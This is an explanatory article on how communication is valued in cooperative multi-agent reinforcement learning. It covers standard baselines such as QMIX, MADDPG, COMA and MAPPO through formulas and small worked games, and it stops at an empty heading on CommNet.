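# Standard baselines for judging communication and coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning

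## When does communication or coordination add something?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot in a warehouse, a car at a junction or a unit in a computer game. The cooperative case, covered here, is the one in which all the agents work for the same reward. Many papers propose a way for such agents to communicate or coordinate, and support it by comparing scores with a few established algorithms, or baselines. Five recur: DRQN, in which each agent has a memory and learns alone; QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team; MADDPG and MAPPO, which train each agent with the help of an evaluator that uses information from the whole team; and CommNet, whose agents pass one another messages. The significance of beating these baselines depends first on the task,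 because on some tasks even perfect messages could not raise the score.

### The standard model of a team

At each time step, every agent receives an observation, usually a partial and private view of the environment, and picks an action. The actions together change the environment's state, and the team receives a single number, the shared reward. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen and done so far.

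The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of agents, and a set of states with a starting distribution;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action;
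- a reward function of the state and the joint action, the same for everyone;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor.

A solution is a joint policy, with one local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) per agent, where hᵢ is the agent's own history of actions and observations. The restriction to hᵢ makes the problem hard because no agent can act on what only a teammate has seen. It also makes the search very large. With two actions and two possible observations per agent, over three steps, one agent has 128 deterministic policies and a team of two has 16,384. Over five steps, the team has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

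Most current methods make learning easier through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history, so it needs no communication channel. A communicating agent also acts on its teammates' messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes this agent's policy as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where τᵢ is its own history and m₋ᵢ the messages.

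### The value of communication

The value of communication in a task is the best return that any team can reach with a channel, minus the best return that any team can reach without one:

value of communication = V(best with channel) − V(best silent)

Both terms range over all possible joint policies, whether or not any known algorithm can find them, so the definition depends on the task and not on the learning algorithm.

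Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, formalize the channel as the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages and a cost for sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message with zero cost. A team with a channel can always send only the null message and play the best silent policy, so the value of communication is never negative, even when other messages have high costs.

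The upper limit comes from the opposite extreme, a channel that is free, instant, error-free and wide enough to carry a whole observation. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that a team with such a channel can do no better than to share every observation at every step. A team that does this can work out which messages the members of any other team would have sent, even if they keep quiet, lie or send summaries, and how they would have acted on them. It can then act the same way, so it scores at least as much. Once all the agents hold the same information, each can compute the same joint plan and carry out its own part, so the team amounts to a single decision-maker controlling all the agents.

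Communication changes the difficulty of the problem as well as the score. Pynadath and Tambe show that finding an optimal silent team is NEXP-complete, which in practice means running time that grows doubly exponentially. With free communication the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for one agent that sees only part of the state. If the pooled observations reveal the full state, it becomes P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time. Real channels are more limited, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes methods that restrict who may send, when, and how much. The best return with such a channel lies between the best return of a silent team and the return of a team that sees everything.

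Agents without a channel can still signal through their actions if their teammates can see those actions. Pynadath and Tambe count such teams as having no communication, so the best silent return includes any gain from this signalling.

### Small games with known answers

In a simple example, agent A sees the result of a fair coin toss, and agent B must name it without seeing it. The team earns 1 if B is right and 0 otherwise. Without messages, B can only guess, so the best expected return is 0.5. If A can send B one bit, the best return rises to 1.0, so the value of communication is 0.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through nearly the same example and gets the same value.

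If B gets a hint that is right 90% of the time, the team scores 0.9 without communicating, and the value of the channel falls to 0.1. If B can see the coin, the channel's value falls to 0, even though A still knows the result and could send it. Sending a teammate information it lacks helps only if it changes what the teammate does, and only by as much as that change improves the team's score.

Penalizing messages lowers the value of communication further. Suppose each message reduces the team's reward by 0.3. A's best way to communicate is to send a message on heads and stay silent on tails, so B can always infer the answer and the average penalty is 0.15. Without the hint, the team earns 0.85 this way, compared with 0.5 without communication. With the hint, it still earns 0.85 by communicating but 0.9 without, so the best team sends no messages.

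The second game has no hidden information. Two agents each choose a left or a right door, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ. A fixed convention (agent 1 goes left, agent 2 goes right) earns 1.0 every time without a message, so the value of communication is 0. Learners can still easily fail. If both choose at random, they succeed half the time. If both run the same neural network on the same input, each goes left with the same probability p, and they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. Giving the network an agent number as an extra input removes this limit, and Foerster and colleagues do so for a similar reason, to let agents that share a network specialise.

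Conventions can also fail when agents from different training runs are paired. One run may settle on "agent 1 left, agent 2 right" and another on the reverse. Each run's own pair scores perfectly, but agent 1 from one run and agent 2 from the other will always collide. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a matching game and notes that average return across runs does not reveal the problem.

A coordination failure can also lose a team more reward than a collision does. In a game from Garrido-Merchán's monograph, two agents receive 0 if both hold back, a large reward (say 10) if both commit, and a penalty (say 20) if only one commits. Once both hold back, neither gains by changing alone, so the team can stay at 0 even though a pair that always commits would earn 10.

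Many tasks mix hidden information with the need to agree. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers search for a victim who is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team earns 10 if both go to the correct side, loses 10 if both go to the wrong side, and receives a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, the best plan without communication is for each rescuer to follow its own signal, which earns 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, the best plan without communication is for both to always go to the same fixed side, which earns 0 on average. With either penalty, a team that can communicate earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.0 if one rescuer sends its signal, a single bit, and both follow it.

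| Game | Best silent return | Best return with a free channel | Value of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, B sees nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Coin, B has a 90% hint | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Coin, B sees the coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Different doors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rescue, penalty 2 for splitting | 5.36 | 6.0 | 0.64 |
| Rescue, penalty 20 for splitting | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The signals are equally good in the two rescue rows, so the value of a message differs between them only because the penalty for failing to agree differs.

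For larger tasks nobody can fill in such a table exactly, but a proof sometimes gives part of it. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) proves a lower bound on the gain from its messaging scheme. The bound grows with the information about an agent's best action that is missing from the agent's own observation. It is loose. In the coin game the true gain is 0.5, but the bound is 0 because it subtracts one bit from the missing information. If A instead sees which of three equally likely symbols came up, the bound is about 0.37 and the true gain is 0.67. The paper has a firmer result for a hospital task, in which three specialists treat 100 patients and each sees only the risk factors of their own specialty. It proves that the best team without communication falls short of the optimum by an amount at least proportional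 to the hidden risk and to the chance that a patient's condition lies outside the treating physician's field.

### Why a measured gain can differ from the true one

Experiments compare trained teams, and trained teams are rarely optimal. If each team falls short of its own best possible return, then

measured gain = value of communication + shortfall of the silent team − shortfall of the communicating team

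The measured gain from communication can be too small because agents may fail to learn to use the channel. Garrido-Merchán points out that adding a channel to a game preserves every equilibrium (an arrangement that no agent can improve by changing alone). The sender's messages mean nothing, the receiver ignores them, and neither has a reason to stop. Game theorists call this babbling, and Foerster and colleagues describe how learners get stuck there. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and otherwise the sender learns to drop it. Early in training the messages are also close to random, and *ClusterComm* (2024) notes that they add variance to an already high-variance learning process. A communicating team can therefore score below a silent one, even though the value of communication is never negative.

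The measured gain from communication can also be too large. Suppose B sees the coin, so messages add nothing. If a badly tuned silent team scores 0.8 and a well-tuned communicating team scores 0.95, the measured gain is still 0.15. The same error can occur in the doors game, where a channel may help two learners settle on different doors when an agent number would have worked as well.

### What a baseline is for

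A return of 0.95 means little unless we know what other agents would have scored on the same task. Baselines provide those scores, and different kinds of baseline support different conclusions.

A rival baseline is a different, complete algorithm, such as QMIX when it is compared with a new communication method. Beating it shows that the new method as a whole scores higher on that task with those settings. The two algorithms usually differ in many parts, so we cannot attribute the margin to any one difference.

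A control is the same method with one thing changed. Foerster and colleagues trained a version of their agents with no communication. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), where a sender guides a receiver to a goal, the control kept the channel but filled it with random messages, so the receiver's best plan was to search every location.

A ceiling estimates the best performance that any communication channel could make possible. *Learning to cooperate* has two ceilings, the performance of a single learning agent that sees the goal and a maximum calculated from the optimal policy. *RGMComm* (2023) uses a ceiling as an objective, designing messages to shrink the performance gap between a communicating team and an ideal team that sees every observation.

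A ceiling can be too high or too low. Foerster and colleagues divide their scores by the best average reward achievable with access to the true state, which may include more than all the agents together could know. In the rescue game, an agent that knew where the victim was would earn 10, while perfect communication earns 6.0. A ceiling that comes from training one central learner can be too low because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Amato notes, which makes a good policy harder to learn. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions.

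The coin game with the 90% hint shows how the kinds of baseline work together. Suppose a new method scores 0.95, a rival scores 0.7, the new method's silent control scores 0.9, and the ceiling is 1.0. The new method beats the rival by 0.25, but its messages add only 0.05, half of the 0.1 they could have added.

### The usual test tasks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), one of a few tasks that many papers use, is a set of small battle maps from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only within a fixed radius, and fights an army controlled by the game's software. Papers usually report the share of battles won.

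The particle environments are simple two-dimensional worlds of moving discs and fixed landmarks. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones that matter most here. In Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker sees the goal, and a mobile listener learns it only through a narrow channel, which makes the task a coin game with movement. In Simple Reference, both agents move and each knows the other's goal. In Simple Spread, the agents must cover several landmarks without colliding, much as in the doors game.

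In traffic junction, cars follow set routes across a grid with one or more crossings. Each car can only advance or brake and sees little or nothing of the others, and the team loses reward when cars collide or take too long. In Level-Based Foraging, agents and food items are placed on a grid, and each has a numeric level. Agents standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. In the Robotic Warehouse, robots carry requested shelves to a workstation and take them back, and the team earns a reward only on delivery, so rewards are rare. In Google Research Football, agents control individual players in a simulated football match, often in short scenarios such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Most of the reward comes from goals.

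## How do the baselines that send no messages work?

A baseline that sends no messages must use one team reward to learn a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each agent. DRQN, QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO all do this, and papers often add four closely related methods, IQL, VDN, COMA and IPPO. DRQN, IQL, VDN and QMIX are value-based methods, which estimate the return from each action and have each agent take the action with the highest estimate. MADDPG, COMA, IPPO and MAPPO are actor-critic methods, which train a policy directly and use value estimates only to adjust it during training.

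### Q-learning with a neural network

Q-learning is a method for one agent. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a step, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If the estimate is 2, the reward 1, the discount factor 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state 3, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the target and the estimate, 1.7. With a learning rate α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17.

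Most tasks have far too many states for a table of estimates. The deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network with parameters θ instead, and training reduces the squared error:

L(θ) = [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

The parameters θ⁻ belong to a target network, an older copy of the main network that the algorithm updates only occasionally, because training can oscillate or diverge when a network supplies its own targets. DQN also stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. It can reuse old experiences because the target uses the best next action under the current estimates, regardless of what the agent did next. This is called off-policy learning. To explore, the agent usually takes a random action with some probability ε, a method called ε-greedy exploration.

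### DRQN and memory

DQN works well only if its input reveals the state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction, so DQN takes the last four screens as input. The paper's deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) instead takes one screen at a time and replaces one layer of DQN with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer whose internal state carries over from step to step. DRQN therefore estimates Q(h, a), where h is the agent's history, rather than Q(s, a).

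To test it, the researchers made Pong "flicker" by blanking each screen with probability 0.5. DRQN still played well, and single units in its LSTM responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. A DQN given the last ten screens had the same history, and the paper presents recurrence as an alternative to stacking screens but reports no systematic advantage in learning. On nine ordinary Atari games, the two networks did about equally well overall, though DRQN scored higher on Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and lower on Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). DRQN coped better when the researchers trained both networks on complete screens and tested them on flickering ones.

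Memory of this kind can recover only what the agent saw earlier. In the coin game, even if agent B remembered every past toss, it would name the next one correctly only half the time.

### Independent Q-learning

Hausknecht and Stone's algorithm has one agent. The simplest way to use it for a team is independent Q-learning (IQL), in which every agent runs its own learner on the team reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Multi-agent papers that list DRQN as a baseline usually mean this combination. Agent i reduces

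Lᵢ(θᵢ) = [r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′; θᵢ⁻) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ; θᵢ)]²

and nothing in the formula refers to what the other agents saw or did.

A small game from Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows what goes wrong. Two agents each choose one of three actions, once, and the team receives the reward in the corresponding cell:

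| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: second** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: third** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents should choose their first action. Let p be the probability that an agent's partner does so. The agent's first action then earns 12p − 12(1 − p) = 24p − 12 on average, and each of its other two actions earns −12p. The first action is better only if 24p − 12 > −12p, or p > 1/3.

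A partner that chooses at random has p = 1/3, so at the start of training all three actions have the same expected reward of −4, and noise determines which way the agents go. If one agent drifts slightly away from its first action, the other agent's first action becomes the worse choice, so that agent drifts too and the pair ends up with a reward of 0. If the drift goes the other way, they reach 12. With a top reward of 8 instead of 12, the threshold rises to 3/8, and random play already pushes both agents towards 0. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, call this trap by its standard name, relative overgeneralisation, and note that it commonly arises when a team loses reward if only some of its members act together.

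The game also shows why it is a problem to treat a learning teammate as part of the environment. The value of an agent's first action can lie anywhere from −12 to 12 depending on how its partner currently plays, although the rules never change. Old experiences in the replay memory therefore reflect how the partner used to play. In longer tasks, an agent may also receive reward for something a teammate did out of its view and credit its own action for it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this spurious reward. IQL has no guarantee of converging, even with unlimited exploration, but *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a surprisingly strong benchmark in practice.

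### VDN: the team value as a sum

The opposite approach is to learn one value for each joint action. The number of joint actions is huge, and Sunehag and colleagues found another difficulty, the "lazy agent". In a simple experiment with a centralised learner, one agent learned a useful policy while the other stayed inactive, because the second agent's early exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward.

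Their value-decomposition network, VDN, takes a middle course. It assumes that the team value is a sum of per-agent terms:

Qₜₒₜ(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Each agent has its own recurrent network, much like a DRQN, but the squared error applies to the sum:

L(θ) = [r + γ maxₐ′ Qₜₒₜ(h′, a′; θ⁻) − Qₜₒₜ(h, a; θ)]²

Suppose two agents' chosen actions have estimates 2 and 3, the reward is 1, and their best next estimates are 2.5 and 3.5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The current sum is 5, so the error is 1.4 and the update raises both agents' estimates. No agent receives a reward of its own, but over many updates each network learns to account for the part of the reward that its own observations and actions predict. If the reward is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent, the decomposition can be exact. The individual estimates need not be expected returns, since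 only their sum has to match the target.

The sum also makes it easy to choose actions. For any joint action,

Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ≤ max Q₁(h₁, ·) + … + max Qₙ(hₙ, ·)

so the agents reach the best joint action if each takes its own best action. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) writes out this short proof, and *QTRAN* (2019) calls the property individual-global-max, or IGM. Eight agents with ten actions each need to compare 80 estimates instead of 100 million. After training, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, each agent keeps its own recurrent network and acts on that alone.

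However, VDN cannot represent an interaction between actions. In the matrix game, if the agents explore uniformly, the additive table closest to the true rewards gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Every row and every column averages −4, so every cell gets −4 − 4 + 4 = −4, and accidents of training decide which actions the agents take. With 8 in place of 12, the best additive fit is about −6.2 for the best joint action and −3.6 for the four joint actions that are worth 0. *QTRAN* reports a training run on that version in which one VDN agent chose its third action and the other its second, which is one of those four joint actions.

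### QMIX: a monotonic mixture

QMIX keeps VDN's easy choice of actions and allows a much wider range of team values. Rashid and colleagues observed that the sum is more than the argument needs. It is enough that the team value never falls when one agent's own value rises:

∂Qₜₒₜ / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Under the monotonicity constraint, Qₜₒₜ never falls when one agent's Q-value rises and the others stay the same. The agents can therefore maximize Qₜₒₜ by each choosing the action with its own highest Q-value. From any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action with its highest Q₁ cannot lower Qₜₒₜ, because Q₁ rises or stays the same. The same holds when agent 2 switches, then agent 3, and so on. Every agent ends up taking its own best action without any step lowering Qₜₒₜ, so no joint action has a higher team value.

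QMIX has three kinds of network. The agent networks are DRQNs that take the agent's current observation and its last action as input and produce Qᵢ. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions, q = (Q₁, …, Qₙ), into the team value. With one hidden layer it has the form

Qₜₒₜ = w₂(s) · σ(W₁(s) q + b₁(s)) + b₂(s)

where σ is an increasing function and every entry of W₁ and w₂ is zero or positive, which enforces the constraint. The third kind, the hypernetworks, produce these weights from the global state s. Each is a single linear layer followed by an absolute value, which removes any minus signs. The biases b₁ and b₂ also come from the state, but they may be negative.

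The state goes through the hypernetworks because, if it went directly into the mixing network alongside the agents' values, the non-negative weights would force Qₜₒₜ to rise with every number in the state description, including the enemy's health. The hypernetworks let the state change how the agents' values are mixed in any way that keeps their weights non-negative.

QMIX is trained like DQN. It draws experiences from a replay memory and reduces the squared difference between Qₜₒₜ and r + γ max Qₜₒₜ(h′, a′, s′; θ⁻). Finding the maximum takes little compute because the constraint lets each agent maximise its own value separately. Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with VDN in a two-step game in which Agent 1 first chooses between two subgames. The first subgame always pays 7. The second pays 0 if both agents choose action A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. The second subgame satisfies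 the constraint, since switching from A to B never lowers the reward, whatever the partner does. However, the best additive fit values both agents choosing B at 6.5 instead of 8. VDN learned a value of 6.51, so it chose the first subgame and received 7. QMIX learned the correct value and received 8.

QMIX cannot represent the true values when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as in the matrix game. If both agents rank their first action highest, the constraint requires a mismatch, where only one agent takes its first action, to be worth at least as much as both agents avoiding it. The true values are −12 for a mismatch and 0 when both avoid it, so the mixing network's best fit gives these eight cells one common value. If all nine joint actions count equally, that value is −6, the top cell (both agents on their first action) keeps its 12, and the squared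 error is 4 × 36 + 4 × 36 = 288. If both agents instead rank their first action lowest, the top cell can be no higher than the mismatches. The best fit then gives those five cells −7.2 and the others 0, for an error of about 461. The first fit has the smaller error, so with equal weights QMIX's best fit picks the right action.

Training weights each joint action by how often the agents played it, because the replay memory stores each play. If both agents play their first action with probability p, that joint action has a weight of p². With these weights, the ranking that leads to a payoff of 0 fits the data better once p falls below about 0.26. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent that has come to prefer another action plays its first with probability ε/3, which is below 0.26 whenever ε is below about 0.77. The pair can then stay at 0, because the wrong ranking keeps fitting the data they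 collect better. Hu and colleagues show the resulting learned table, which has −12 along the first row and column and 0 elsewhere.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute the same weakness to weighting all joint actions equally. Their example is the version of the matrix with 8 in the corner, and they say QMIX's best fit to it is the same wrong table. That table is not the best fit, because it misses the corner by 20, a squared error of 400, while a table with 8 in the corner and −6 elsewhere has an error of 288. Their general claim does hold for other rewards. With a top reward of 6, for instance, the wrong ranking has the smaller error (about 259). Their remedy gives full weight to joint actions that Qₜₒₜ undervalues and a smaller weight to the rest, and they prove that a small enough weight recovers the best joint action.

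QMIX can still lead a team to the right choice when it cannot represent the true values. In the doors game, each agent's best door depends on the other's, so no monotonic mixture fits the rewards exactly. The best fit gives 1 to one of the two conventions and 1/3 to every other outcome, and a team that acts on it earns the full reward. VDN's best fit gives 1/2 to every outcome. Hu and colleagues found that the monotonicity constraint helped agents learn from fewer samples in SMAC.

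Hidden information is a second limit. In the coin game, the hypernetworks receive the coin's side during training as part of the global state. But agent B's own values depend only on B's history, which is the same for heads and tails. The state can shrink the weight on B's values but cannot reverse their order, so B ranks "heads" and "tails" the same way whichever side came up, and the team still earns 0.5.

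### MADDPG: a critic for the whole team

An actor-critic method trains two networks per agent. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of what the policy does. In the basic version the training step follows the policy gradient,

∇J = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Q]

which makes an action more likely in proportion to the value Q that the critic gives it. In the independent version, each agent has a critic with only local inputs.

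With many agents, this gradient becomes noisy. Imagine N agents who each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if all pick the same particular one. A single trial contains any useful signal with probability 0.5ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, make a similar argument and propose MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Its actor μᵢ(oᵢ) produces one definite action from the agent's own observation. Its critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) takes all the agents' actions and some state information x, such as all their observations. Training repeats these steps:

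1. Each agent acts on its own observation, plus some random noise for exploration, and the algorithm stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards in a replay memory.
2. For a random batch, slowly changing target copies of the actors propose the next actions, and each critic moves towards y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′).
3. Each actor moves in the direction ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇ₐᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The second factor gives the change in the agent's own action that would raise the critic's estimate, and the first converts it into a change in the actor's parameters.

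MADDPG is off-policy. Lowe and colleagues justify its replay memory by observing that, once all the agents' actions are inputs, the probability of the next state no longer depends on which policies chose them. Old experience therefore still describes the environment correctly, which isn't true for independent learners.

The original MADDPG actors had no recurrent memory, so when MADDPG is the baseline on a task where agents must remember, a recurrent method has an advantage unrelated to messages. MADDPG's agents also communicate in Speaker-Listener, even though MADDPG adds no channel of its own there, because the speaker's signal is one of its actions and the environment passes it on. In the original tests, MADDPG's listener reached the right landmark 84% of the time.

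Step 3 also requires actions that can change by tiny amounts, like the force on a motor. A choice between "left" and "right" has no such gradient. Lowe and colleagues used a substitute called the Gumbel-Softmax. The actor outputs a score ζⱼ for each action j, the algorithm adds random noise gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, and a softmax with temperature τ turns the results into proportions:

yⱼ = exp((ζⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ζₖ + gₖ)/τ)

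If the noisy scores are 2, 1 and 0, the proportions are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature τ = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. In the straight-through form that MADDPG uses, the agent takes the single action with the highest noisy score, but the gradient passes back as if it had taken the mixture. This mismatch biases the gradient. A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradients more extreme.

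Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, found that the original code and a later benchmark both appeared to leave the Gumbel-Softmax temperature at 1. They tried four alternatives on nine grid-world tasks from Level-Based Foraging and the Robotic Warehouse, and the best raised returns by up to 55%. MADDPG's weakness therefore comes partly from the Gumbel-Softmax, which matters for communication research because many of its grid tasks have discrete actions. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) needed the same modification to include MADDPG in its comparisons.

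### COMA: what did this agent's action add?

When the whole team receives one reward, an agent that acted badly still sees its action become more likely if its teammates did well. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this with COMA. A single centralised critic estimates Q(s, a) for the joint action, and each agent learns from the difference between that value and the average over the actions it might have taken instead, with its teammates' actions fixed:

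Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

The sum runs over agent i's own actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. In the matrix game, suppose agent 1 still chooses at random and agent 2 has just played its first action. Agent 1's average value is (12 − 12 − 12)/3 = −4, so its first action has an advantage of 16 and each of the others has −8. The critic computes the action values in one pass, because it takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of the agent's own actions. COMA trains on-policy, meaning on experience from the current policies. Its agents share one actor network, which takes an agent identifier as input.

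### IPPO and MAPPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used single-agent method that limits how far each update can move the policy. After collecting fresh experience, it compares the new probability of each action with the probability when the agent took it, ρ = π_new(aᵢ | oᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | oᵢ), and maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)]

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set c to 0.2. For an action with probability 0.20, the formula then gives no further gain from raising the probability above 0.24 if the action turned out well, or from lowering it below 0.16 if it turned out badly.

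The advantage comes from a critic V that estimates return without considering a particular action. For each step, PPO computes δ = r + γV(next input) − V(current input), then adds up the current and later δ values with shrinking weights. PPO counts as on-policy because it has no replay memory and discards each batch after a few updates.

In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs PPO with a critic that takes only that agent's own observation. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs only in the critic's input, which contains information about the whole team. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines the two this way and gives MAPPO's critic the global state, or all the agents' observations joined together if the environment supplies no state. In the paper's football scenarios, each agent already observes the full state, so MAPPO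 and IPPO are the same algorithm there. Neither method has an equivalent of COMA's correction for teammates' actions.

IPPO often performs far better than earlier independent learners. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected that its clipping limits the damage from teammates whose behavior keeps changing. When they removed it, IPPO performed poorly on six SMAC maps, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for the loss. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) still uses IPPO as the main baseline for teams of differing agents, each learning from an individual reward.

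### What a centralised critic can and cannot do

A centralised critic influences the agents only through the training updates, and the team discards it after training. If B in the coin game trains with a critic that observes the coin, the critic values the answer "heads" at 1 when the coin lands heads and at 0 when it lands tails. B's policy must still give each answer with the same probability in both cases, because its input is the same. The updates make "heads" more likely half the time and "tails" more likely the other half, and the average return stays at 0.5. Centralised training can help a team find a good silent policy, such as a convention in the doors game, but it cannot raise the best return possible without messages.

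It is less obvious that the extra information often fails to improve even the learning. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a fully trained local critic equals the average of the centralised one over what the teammates might have seen and done:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

The two kinds of critic therefore give the agents the same policy gradient on average. In the matrix game, a centralised critic soon learns that the agents earn 12 when both play their first action. But agent 1's update still weights 12 and −12 by how often agent 2 plays each action, so the average is again 24p − 12 and the threshold is still 1/3. COMA's correction does not change the threshold either. If agent 2 plays at random, the advantages of agent 1's first action against agent 2's three actions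 are 16, −8 and −8, which average 0. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar game 50 times per method, with a top reward of 11 and a penalty of 30 for one kind of mismatch. With either critic, the agents settled on a joint action worth 5, while a single controller for both agents found the one worth 11.

They also prove that the gradient from a centralised critic varies at least as much as the gradient from a local one. In the coin game, the local critic always values "heads" at 0.5, while the centralised critic returns 1 or 0 with equal chance, which has the same average but a variance of 0.25. The local critic has already averaged over what B cannot observe, whereas with a centralised critic this averaging has to happen in the policy updates, over many samples.

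The proofs assume critics that have finished learning and take histories as inputs, whereas MAPPO and COMA often use the global state. A centralised critic is usually easier to train because its targets are less noisy, so it may be less biased at any given moment. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off, and in their experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, neither critic was better overall. The two did about equally well on most tasks, including SMAC. Local critics were more reliable in several navigation tasks, and their lead in a game of catching a moving target grew as the grid expanded from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. In a task where two agents can listen for a tiger before opening a door, the team with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, giving up the high reward to avoid the worst penalty.

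The table below sets the algorithms side by side.

| Algorithm | Information in training | Information when acting | Experience | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRQN as independent learners (IQL) | Own history, team reward | Own history | Off-policy | How an action's value depends on teammates' actions |
| VDN | All histories and actions | Own history | Off-policy | Any team value that is not a sum of per-agent terms |
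| QMIX | All histories and actions, global state | Own history | Off-policy | Team values in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on teammates' simultaneous actions or on facts hidden from it |
| MADDPG | All observations and actions | Own observation (no memory in the original) | Off-policy | No limit on the critic; the actors cannot link their random choices |
| COMA | Global state or all histories, all actions | Own history | On-policy | No limit on the critic; the actors cannot link their random choices |
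| IPPO | Own observations and actions, team reward | Own observation or history | On-policy | In the critic, anything the agent cannot observe; the actors cannot link their random choices |
| MAPPO | Global state or all observations | Own observation or history | On-policy | In the critic, separate values for different actions; the actors cannot link their random choices |

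## How do CommNet and later communicating methods pass messages?

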